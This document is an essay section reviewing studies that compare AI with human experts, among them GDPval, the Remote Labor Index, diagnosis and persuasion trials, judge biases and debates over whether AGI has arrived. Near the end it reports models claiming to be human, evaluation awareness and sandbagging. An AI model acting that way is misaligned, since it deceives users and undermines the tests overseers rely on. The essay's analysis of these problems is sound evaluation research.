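OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) most closely resembles the preference version. It covers 44 occupations, from accountants and nurses to film editors and concierges, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. The researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mainly of computer work.

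Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a human expert's finished work. One accounting task, for example, is a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

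The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognised an AI's work could have scored it higher or lower as a result.

The requests were also more helpful than most people's. Experts rated 89 per cent of them as well specified. When the researchers cut them to 42 per cent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A judge in Schrittwieser's test might well type a vague request, but could clarify it in the next turn.

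### From 48 to 85 per cent

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 paper. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. The figure for GPT-5 was 38.8 per cent, according to the news site CoinGeek. OpenAI ran the trial and published the result even though a competitor's model came first, which is some reassurance that the trial was fair.

Scores rose quickly after that. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives GPT-5.2 a "win rate" of 70.9 per cent in December 2025, and AI News reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Neither source separates wins from ties, and a "win rate" may include ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define it as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's, but the 39.0 per cent they list for GPT-5 almost matches CoinGeek's figure for wins and draws together. The later scores probably include ties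 too. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties.

Newer models have done the same tasks, but mostly in competition with each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 Elo points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. The nine-point lead means Opus 5.5 should win about 51 per cent of comparisons between the two. The scores don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

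Some researchers also replace the human graders with an AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used a small Gemini model as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72 per cent). Human experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time in the original study, so the AI judge looks about as good as a second expert. But with only 32 comparisons, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 per cent.

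### What a loss costs

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was that it was acceptable but not as good. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons, roughly one piece of its work in 55 would have been catastrophic in real use. In 23 per cent of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

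Checking the AI's work also takes time. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who tries the AI once and does the whole job themselves if the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5, this expert would finish only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone, and with GPT-4o they would be slower. If GPT-5.5 works as quickly as GPT-5 did, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.3 times. That is a large gain, but much smaller than its score of 85 per cent might suggest, because the expert still has to review every attempt.

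### Freelance projects

AI does far worse on the longer and more varied projects of the *Remote Labor Index*. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs, and most come from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

The comparison isn't blind, because evaluators see the professional's work labelled as the reference. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief at least as well. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI wins or ties.

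The best AI agent scored 2.5 per cent when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's first published score, 16.1 per cent, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished, The Decoder reported. The July scores are the latest on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but developers have since released stronger models.

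GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of the time on GDPval (if that figure includes ties) and 6.3 per cent on the freelance projects. The type of work seems a likelier cause of the gap than the length of the projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken humans longer. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require 3D modelling, video or audio software, which AI agents still operate badly. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it submitted was crude and misshapen.

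Knowing which work was the AI's may also have made the evaluators stricter, but this can hardly explain most of the gap, because many of the failures were obvious. Among the agents tested at the launch, over a third of the failed projects were incomplete, with missing files or videos that ended too early.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators about older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, though it still ranked the models nearly correctly. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which an AI that can't use the software won't do.

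In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an AI could do a whole job.

### Prose

Writing is one of the easier kinds of work to compare blind, since the reader sees only the words, but the models of 2025 did poorly at it. On GDPval, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46 per cent on PDFs, 48 per cent on slides and 50 per cent on miscellaneous formats, but much lower on plain text. Even GPT-5, the best model on plain text, scored low there. The Decoder suspects that tidy layout won over some graders even when the content was no better. That is plausible, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, which may explain the gap instead.

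Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and three leading AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the AI had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI for both style and quality.

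So the same human writers won or lost depending on who judged and how the researchers had prepared the AI. The readers chose directly, as in the preference version, but the study reports their choices as odds ratios from a statistical model, not as win rates. Success with short imitations also does not show that an AI could write a better novel, or a better short story in its own style.

### Diagnosis

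When a medical case has a known answer, diagnoses can be checked against it, so no judge has to pick the better reply. Microsoft has twice compared doctors with MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosis. The doctors and the system work through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests, and then name the disease.

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's AI system correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 generalist doctors were right in about 20 per cent. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Few doctors would practise like that, so the comparison favoured the AI.

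Microsoft's second study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly addresses this criticism because this time the doctors had reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases and the doctors in 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

The AI led by 47 percentage points on the hardest cases and by 33 on the ordinary ones. Generalists are at a particular disadvantage with rare diseases because they normally refer patients who have them to a specialist. An organiser of the preference version would therefore want those specialists on the human side.

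These are separate accuracy scores, not a win rate. Two doctors can both name the right disease while only one explains it so that the patient understands, and a judge might find one wrong diagnosis much more dangerous than another.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that compared AI with a wide range of human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

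The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

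Each participant talked to one persuader per conversation and never compared two, so these are also separate scores. They don't measure quality as a careful judge would, because participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. An expert judge who checked the claims might have preferred the debater.

Blinding was weak in practice because the AI sent 294 words at a time in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, participants rated it as more human, and it did no better than debaters who had returned for extra coaching. So whether the AI won or drew level depended on the time allowed for a reply, which Schrittwieser leaves open.

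The coaching comes closer than anything else in these studies to Schrittwieser's rule that each side sees the other's replies. For eight hours, 43 of the debaters used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. In a typed conversation, a person who copies the AI's approach still can't write replies as quickly.

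The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' was no longer detectable.

### Against the 50 and 95 per cent marks

Only GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can be compared with Schrittwieser's thresholds for AGI and ASI, and only as ranges, because they count a tie as a full win and he counts it as half. If an AI won or tied 84.9 per cent of comparisons, its win rate by his scoring would be between 42.45 per cent, if it never won outright, and 84.9 per cent, if there were no ties. The table gives these ranges, assuming that all the published figures include ties.

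| AI | Benchmark | Wins and ties | Possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GDPval | 47.6% | 23.8–47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | GDPval | 70.9% | 35.5–70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | GDPval | 84.9% | 42.5–84.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Remote Labor Index | 6.3% | 3.1–6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | 7.9–15.8% |

GPT-5.5 is almost certainly past the 50 per cent mark on GDPval. It lost 15.1 per cent of its comparisons, so it passes if it won more than 15.1 per cent, which it did unless at least 69.8 per cent were ties. GPT-5.2 is probably past the mark too, but this is less certain because it would fall short if more than about 42 per cent of its comparisons were ties.

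No published result reaches a 95 per cent win rate. An AI with that rate can lose at most one comparison in twenty, and GPT-5.5 lost about three in twenty. Even if its 84.9 per cent counted only wins and every other comparison was a tie, its win rate would be 92.5 per cent, counting each tie as half a win.

No AI with a published score on the freelance projects comes close to even the lower mark. GPT-5.5 would therefore count as an AGI if the judge asked for the kind of work in GDPval, but not if the judge asked for freelance animation. If half the requests came from each benchmark, its win rate would be at most 45.6 per cent.

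Disagreement between judges also makes the higher mark harder to reach. Suppose there are no ties and every judge has a 95 per cent chance of choosing the AI's work. Two judges will then agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and they would agree more often if the chance varied between comparisons but still averaged 95 per cent. GDPval's experts agreed 71 per cent of the time in 2025. At that level of agreement, no AI could have a win rate above about 82 per cent. Experts will presumably agree more often as the AI's work improves relative to human work, but they may never agree about 90 per cent of the time on work that depends partly on taste, such as slide design.

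### What nobody has tried

The table shows how far each study is from a full session of the preference version.

| Study | Choice of task | Exchanges | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Fixed in advance by professionals | One | One professional | Share of wins and ties |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Fixed in advance from past projects | One | One freelancer | Share of wins and ties |
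| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Fixed in advance by the researchers | One | One trained writer | Choices, as odds ratios |
| Microsoft AI | Fixed in advance from medical cases | Several questions and tests | One generalist doctor | Separate accuracy scores |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten policy issues that the debaters helped to choose | 2 to 10 | One persuader | Separate changes in opinion |

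No study let the judges choose the tasks. A judge with that freedom who noticed the trouble with 3D models could have asked for another 3D model, but the graders could only grade the tasks they were given. GDPval's graded set also has only five tasks for each occupation, which is too few to show whether an AI matches social workers, for instance.

No study had a judge compare an AI with an expert over many turns while both learned from the verdicts. GDPval's graders saw only finished work and couldn't ask for changes. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, although a freelancer who misreads a brief would normally hear about it from the client and fix the work. Hackenburg and colleagues studied real conversations, but the debaters didn't learn how they had done until the coaching.

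Every study compared the AI with one human at a time rather than a panel of experts working together. In Microsoft's 2025 trial, MAI-DxO simulated a panel of doctors discussing the case, while each real doctor worked alone.

Cost is probably one reason for these gaps. Measuring a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 turns. If each turn is a task like GDPval's, which takes the expert 404 minutes and the judge 109, the measurement requires about 3,300 hours of work, or $172,000 at the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used. If nine experts each attempted every task and submitted the best result, the measurement would take 24,000 hours and cost about $1.3 million. One expert answering all 385 requests in a single session would need more than a year of full-time work.

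## What the test is worth for evaluating AI

A full trial of the preference version would cost far more than giving an AI a fixed list of questions, so it is worth running only if it measures something the list can't.

### What a live judge adds

Most evaluations of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2020) writes that AI systems usually reach the human score soon after a benchmark is published, sometimes by exploiting statistical quirks in the data. Researchers then replace the benchmark with a harder one. This is how SQuAD 2.0 replaced SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, and SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a set of language tasks.

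A judge who makes up questions during the session avoids part of this problem, because developers can't train an AI on a question that doesn't exist yet. They can still train it on the kinds of question judges tend to ask. But an AI that can answer any question of a certain kind has a real ability, which an AI that has memorised the published questions may lack.

The judge can also ask follow-up questions. An AI that correctly answers a question about the tax on a sale may understand the rule or may have seen the question before. To find out which, the judge can change the date of the sale and ask again. A benchmark can do this only if its designers foresaw the doubt and included the second question.

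Choosing questions based on earlier answers also makes each one more informative, because a good judge can move on from questions the AI finds easy. In the simplest statistical model of exams, the information a question gives about someone's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is their chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and 0.0475 when p is 95 per cent. A hundred questions that an AI answers correctly 95 per cent of the time therefore give only as much information as 19 that it answers correctly half the time.

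Comparison with people also makes the score meaningful. Hernández-Orallo cites an AI that scored 999,990 points at Pac-Man, where the best human score was about 266,330. The AI's score is nearly four times as high, but this ratio means little because the designers could have awarded points differently. A win rate of 50 per cent against tax advisers is easier to interpret, because it means judges prefer the AI's advice as often as the advisers'.

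Hernández-Orallo objects that letting the judge converse freely makes the test a poor measure, because open conversation is too unstructured to give consistent results. The best reply is to use many judges, have each of them test every AI, and report how much their results differ.

### Turing testing and adversarial testing

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two ways to evaluate AI. In Turing testing, a judge questions a real entity and an imitator and tries to tell which is which. In adversarial testing, a tester gives the AI tasks, scores the results and uses them to choose the next task. The AI has nobody to imitate. In both cases, he wants the judge or tester to be a machine that learns during the test.

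The detection version is a Turing test with a human judge. The preference version is only partly a Turing test, because the AI doesn't have to imitate anyone, but its score still depends on how well a human does the same task.

The difference matters most once AI overtakes people. Hernández-Orallo puts the Turing Test in a category he calls "ceiling", where human performance is the goal and nothing can exceed it. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, also notes that a machine can at best match the human in the standard test. In the preference version, the AI can beat the human, but its score can't rise above 100 per cent, so two AIs that won every turn would score the same even if one was far better.

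Adversarial testing can continue past this point if the tester can make the tasks harder without using people as the standard. In an image recognition test, for example, the tester can blur the pictures or add more objects. Other tasks have answers that don't depend on human opinion, such as whether a patient develops brain cancer within five years. An AI that predicts this more accurately than every doctor will score higher than all of them.

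Hernández-Orallo's tester looks for tasks that the AI has about an even chance of completing, rather than for its weak points as an adversarial judge would. Hernández-Orallo points out that anyone can make an AI fail by setting very hard tasks, and that such failures reveal little.

If an AI is weak in one field out of ten, an adversarial judge would ask only about that field and report a very low win rate. A tester using Hernández-Orallo's approach would adjust the difficulty in every field and report ten separate results. Those results are more useful for choosing an AI for a job, but the judge's win rate is better for checking a claim that the AI has no weak fields.

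### What judges reward

The preference version measures quality only if judges prefer the better reply. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated what influences users' votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They analysed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025. For each reply, they had an AI score factual accuracy from 0 to 10 and recorded thirteen features of style.

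Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but a fully accurate reply would beat an otherwise similar one with an accuracy score of 7 only 57 per cent of the time. A reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60 per cent of the time. The study measured length on a logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation longer means very roughly three times as long. If the two effects add up, a reply that is one standard deviation longer but three points less accurate would win about 53 per cent of the time.

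These figures may understate how much accuracy matters, because the AI that scored accuracy made mistakes. When the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high, a second AI's score fell in the same group as the first's for only 81 per cent of replies.

Layout and vocabulary may influence judges too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French website of the same kind. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning, after allowing for length and for which model wrote each reply. This is a correlation, and a reply with well-chosen bold text may also be better organised.

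The evidence from medicine is more worrying. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of the answers' quality. The preferred answers were longer and tended to get lower ratings on the points most important for safety. When case descriptions were long, the AI systems made many more errors but hardly ever became more cautious.

A preference for longer replies isn't always a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to compare answers that had deliberately been made better or worse. The judges chose the better answer 66.9 per cent of the time. If they had always chosen the longer one, they would have been right 99.3 per cent of the time. The study then reversed the lengths and asked the judges to choose again, but it still could not separate a bias towards length from a response to the content.

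Confidence and flattery could mislead judges as well, as false claims did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Judges also have different preferences, and an AI can do better if it knows them. Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro what a user liked and estimated that the user would prefer the resulting reply to the model's ordinary one 68 per cent of the time. That is a lead of about 130 Elo points from adding an instruction to the same model. Much of the gain came from adding or leaving out links.

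In Schrittwieser's test, both sides could learn the judge's taste from the verdicts. Fradkin and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of such feedback, as many as in the example session used for the win-rate calculations, and found that this gave 58 per cent of the benefit of knowing the user's taste completely. Schrittwieser might not object, since an assistant that learns what you like is more useful, but it is a problem for an organiser who wants to measure correctness.

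Organisers can reduce these biases by limiting both sides to the same length and format, or by correcting for them statistically, as Arena has done in its rankings. But a length limit also removes a real advantage when the longer reply is more complete. It seems better to choose judges who know the subject and pay them to check the facts before they decide.

### Judges who know too little

A judge with no bias can still fail to recognise the better reply. Suppose there are no ties, the AI's reply is better in a share q of turns, and the judge picks the better reply with probability a. The AI then wins when it is better and the judge notices, or when it is worse and the judge doesn't:

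measured win rate = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

| Judge picks the better reply | AI better in 20% of turns | AI better in 50% | AI better in 80% | AI better in 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| 95% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 95% |

If judges can only guess, every AI will win about 50 per cent of the time, which is Schrittwieser's mark for AGI. If judges are as accurate as those in *JudgmentBench*, an AI that is better every time will win 67 per cent of the time, far below the 95 per cent mark for ASI. To reach that mark, it would need judges who are right at least 95 per cent of the time.

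Such judges become harder to find as AI improves. An AI near the ASI mark beats the best experts almost every time, yet those experts are the people most qualified to judge its replies. Hernández-Orallo argues that training and practice make people better judges only up to a point, and he doubts that people can keep inventing hard enough problems. He asks, for instance, whether anyone can still think of a chess position with a way out that a computer can't find.

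One remedy is to set tasks whose results are easy to check. For instance, a judge can run a proof through a proof-checking program even if no human could have found the proof. Hernández-Orallo points out that a translated poem is much harder to assess. The claim that a route is the shortest is also much harder to assess, because the judge has to rule out all the other routes.

This remedy lets the test work above human level, but only in fields where such checks exist. An organiser who relied on it entirely would learn little about an AI's ability to give legal advice or teach.

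Hernández-Orallo's solution is to replace human judges with machines, which can improve along with the systems they test. That may eventually be necessary, but machine judges can have blind spots too. For example, one greatly overrated GPT-5.5's freelance projects.

### Models that judge each other

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a post on the blog of the Poggio lab at MIT, suggests ranking AI models by whether one can pass as another, without human judges or opponents.

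To compare model A with model B, the organiser makes B the judge and tells A to pretend to be B. B talks either to another copy of itself or to A, with equal probability, and then guesses which it was. A ranks at least as high as B, written A ≥ B, if B guesses correctly with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance whose size Mitropolsky leaves open. A ranks strictly higher if B also can't pass as A when A is the judge.

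The idea is that if B can't tell A from itself, A must be able to do everything that B can both do and check. Each new model could be compared with the one before, so the ranking could continue far beyond human ability. Mitropolsky also argues that publicity would improve the test, because models that have read about it should become better at questioning and imitating each other. A benchmark, by contrast, loses its value once its answers are online.

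However, B may recognise itself by its style. A much more capable model could then fail because it can't reproduce B's favourite phrases, just as a helicopter fails French's seagull test. In an earlier trial, Claude usually detected Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus after a few exchanges, but this doesn't show that Gemini was less capable.

The test might also fail to rank many pairs of models. Its definition doesn't guarantee that any two can be compared, although Mitropolsky says they can. If A is much better at chess and B is much better at Finnish, each can expose the other by using its stronger skill, so neither ranks above the other, and they aren't equal either. This could happen often if AI abilities remain uneven. Two models that are both bad at judging would each accept the other and rank as equals, even if one was far better at everything else.

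A ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. Mitropolsky proves this only for models that sometimes ask the other participant to imitate a third model when judging, and whose imitations do not depend on the earlier conversation. A judge may also consult a fresh copy of itself.

In the proof, B judges A and asks it to imitate C. If C could tell A's imitation from B's, B could discover the difference by having a copy of itself play C and examine the conversation. B would then know that it was talking to A, which contradicts A ≥ B. So A's imitation of C must be as good as B's, which is good enough to fool C.

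The proof does not account for the size of ε, and small differences could add up over a long chain of models, as they do in Roko's argument. In March 2026, Mitropolsky's group was still testing current models against each other. Even if the experiments succeed, the ranking would show only which of two models is ahead, not by how much.

### Models that admit to being AI

In the detection version, the judge can simply ask, "Are you an AI?" A model that answers honestly fails, whatever its abilities.

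The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often this would happen. For its *RealityTest*, 784 people wrote or spoke 3,152 messages that they might use to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 per cent of people asked directly. Others asked whether the other party was married, or requested a video call or a cupcake recipe. In response to the direct questions, 17 text models identified themselves as AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time. Across all the interactions, GPT-4o did so in 13 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 86 per cent, so the newer model would do worse in a detection test for a reason unrelated to ability.

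An organiser can largely remove this obstacle. A single sentence telling the models never to say they were AI reduced the rates to between 3 and 27 per cent. Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?* and found that all eight hid their identity when instructed to. Seven claimed to be human even without an instruction if that helped with the task.

Honesty does not yet prevent most models from passing, but the result depends on the organiser's instructions and whether the model follows them. AISI wants models to disclose their identity reliably, and the EU and California already have laws on disclosure. If developers achieve this, the most trustworthy models will fail the test because they will disclose that they are AIs.

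Pantsar objects more generally to linking intelligence with deception. In the standard test, the machine has to impersonate someone, while the human can just be themselves. Pantsar proposes placing the AI in a community of people who interact regularly and don't know a test is under way. The AI passes if, after enough interaction, they can't identify it as a machine. Ideally, its developers would have aimed at humanlike intelligence rather than at passing the test.

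This would make specialised tricks less useful, but an honest model would still fail if a member of the community asked it what it is, because it would have to lie to pass. The proposal also conflicts with the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI.

The preference version avoids the problem because the AI doesn't need to claim to be human. The organisers only have to remove any remarks that reveal who wrote what.

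### Models that recognise a test

An AI may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

An AI can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not the AI thinks it is being tested. The post quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of its automated audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the behaviour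 changed or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how serious the problem is.

An AI that recognises a test might also perform below its ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research from December 2025, says that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. That research is now a year old and predates the current models.

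In the preference version, an AI that deliberately underperforms can only lower its score. If its true win rate is 95 per cent but it deliberately loses a tenth of its turns, it scores 85.5 per cent, which is below the ASI mark. A pass is therefore good evidence of ability, but an AI may fail because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. In the detection version, underperforming can help the AI to pass, so the score is a much less reliable measure of its ability.

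### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are already AGI. (This is not the Bergen who ran the five-minute trials.) Writing for UC San Diego, Erika Johnson explains that they require strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, because no individual human would meet all those conditions.

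Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers. The first, Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert level, includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without trying "to peer inside their heads", and should judge machines the same way.

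Their first tier resembles the detection version with a short session and ordinary judges. The expert tier is closer to the preference version at the 50 per cent mark, but without an adversarial judge. The AI has to do expert work in several fields but doesn't have to match the best expert in every field, so one weak field doesn't disqualify it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this weakens the original meaning of AGI. They want an AI to perform robustly in many environments, cope reliably with new situations and pursue its own goals. In their view, developers can train for benchmarks, and the Turing Test is as easy to game as any other, since Eugene Goostman did well by exploiting judges who weren't experts.

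The first two requirements resemble the preference version with an adversarial judge, unfamiliar tasks and long sessions. No version of the test covers the third, because the judge sets every task. Chen and colleagues reject that requirement anyway, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The philosopher Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought they dismissed it too quickly and found it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals when circumstances change.

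Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and new situations, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well on METR's long tasks and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. They also dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known methods, sometimes on obscure questions, but that criticism is hard to apply to the cycle double cover conjecture. Their doubts about ordinary work are better supported, since leading models still fell short in Epoch AI's trial.

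Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can hide different ways of thinking. In one experiment, language models often classified news sources as people did. But when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. This seems a better argument for making behavioural tests stricter than for rejecting them, because a judge could expose the difference by asking both participants how sure they were.

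The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in the Daily Nous comments. He takes the lookup-table argument to show that behaviour alone can never be enough, and thinks it matters how the machine works and that engineers built it. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the two sides disagree about.

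Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but later say it is biased to demand tasks that involve the body. A strong Turing Test at least makes clear which tasks count, because the channel determines them.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and to Chen and colleagues' slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Much of the dispute does seem to be about which standard "AGI" implies. The table shows the version of the test closest to each standard.

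| Standard | Closest version of the test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first tier | Detection version, short session, ordinary judges | – |
| Chen and colleagues, expert tier | Preference version at 50%, no search for weak fields | – |
| Chen and colleagues, superhuman tier | Preference version near 95% | Discoveries that take longer than a session |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Preference version, adversarial judge, unfamiliar tasks, long sessions | The AI's own goals |
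| Maudlin | None | How the AI produces its replies |

A trial could therefore give each side the result it expects. The AI with one weak field passes if the judge spreads questions evenly across fields, which would satisfy Chen and colleagues. If an adversarial judge asks only about the weak field, the AI fails, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say that it lacks general intelligence.
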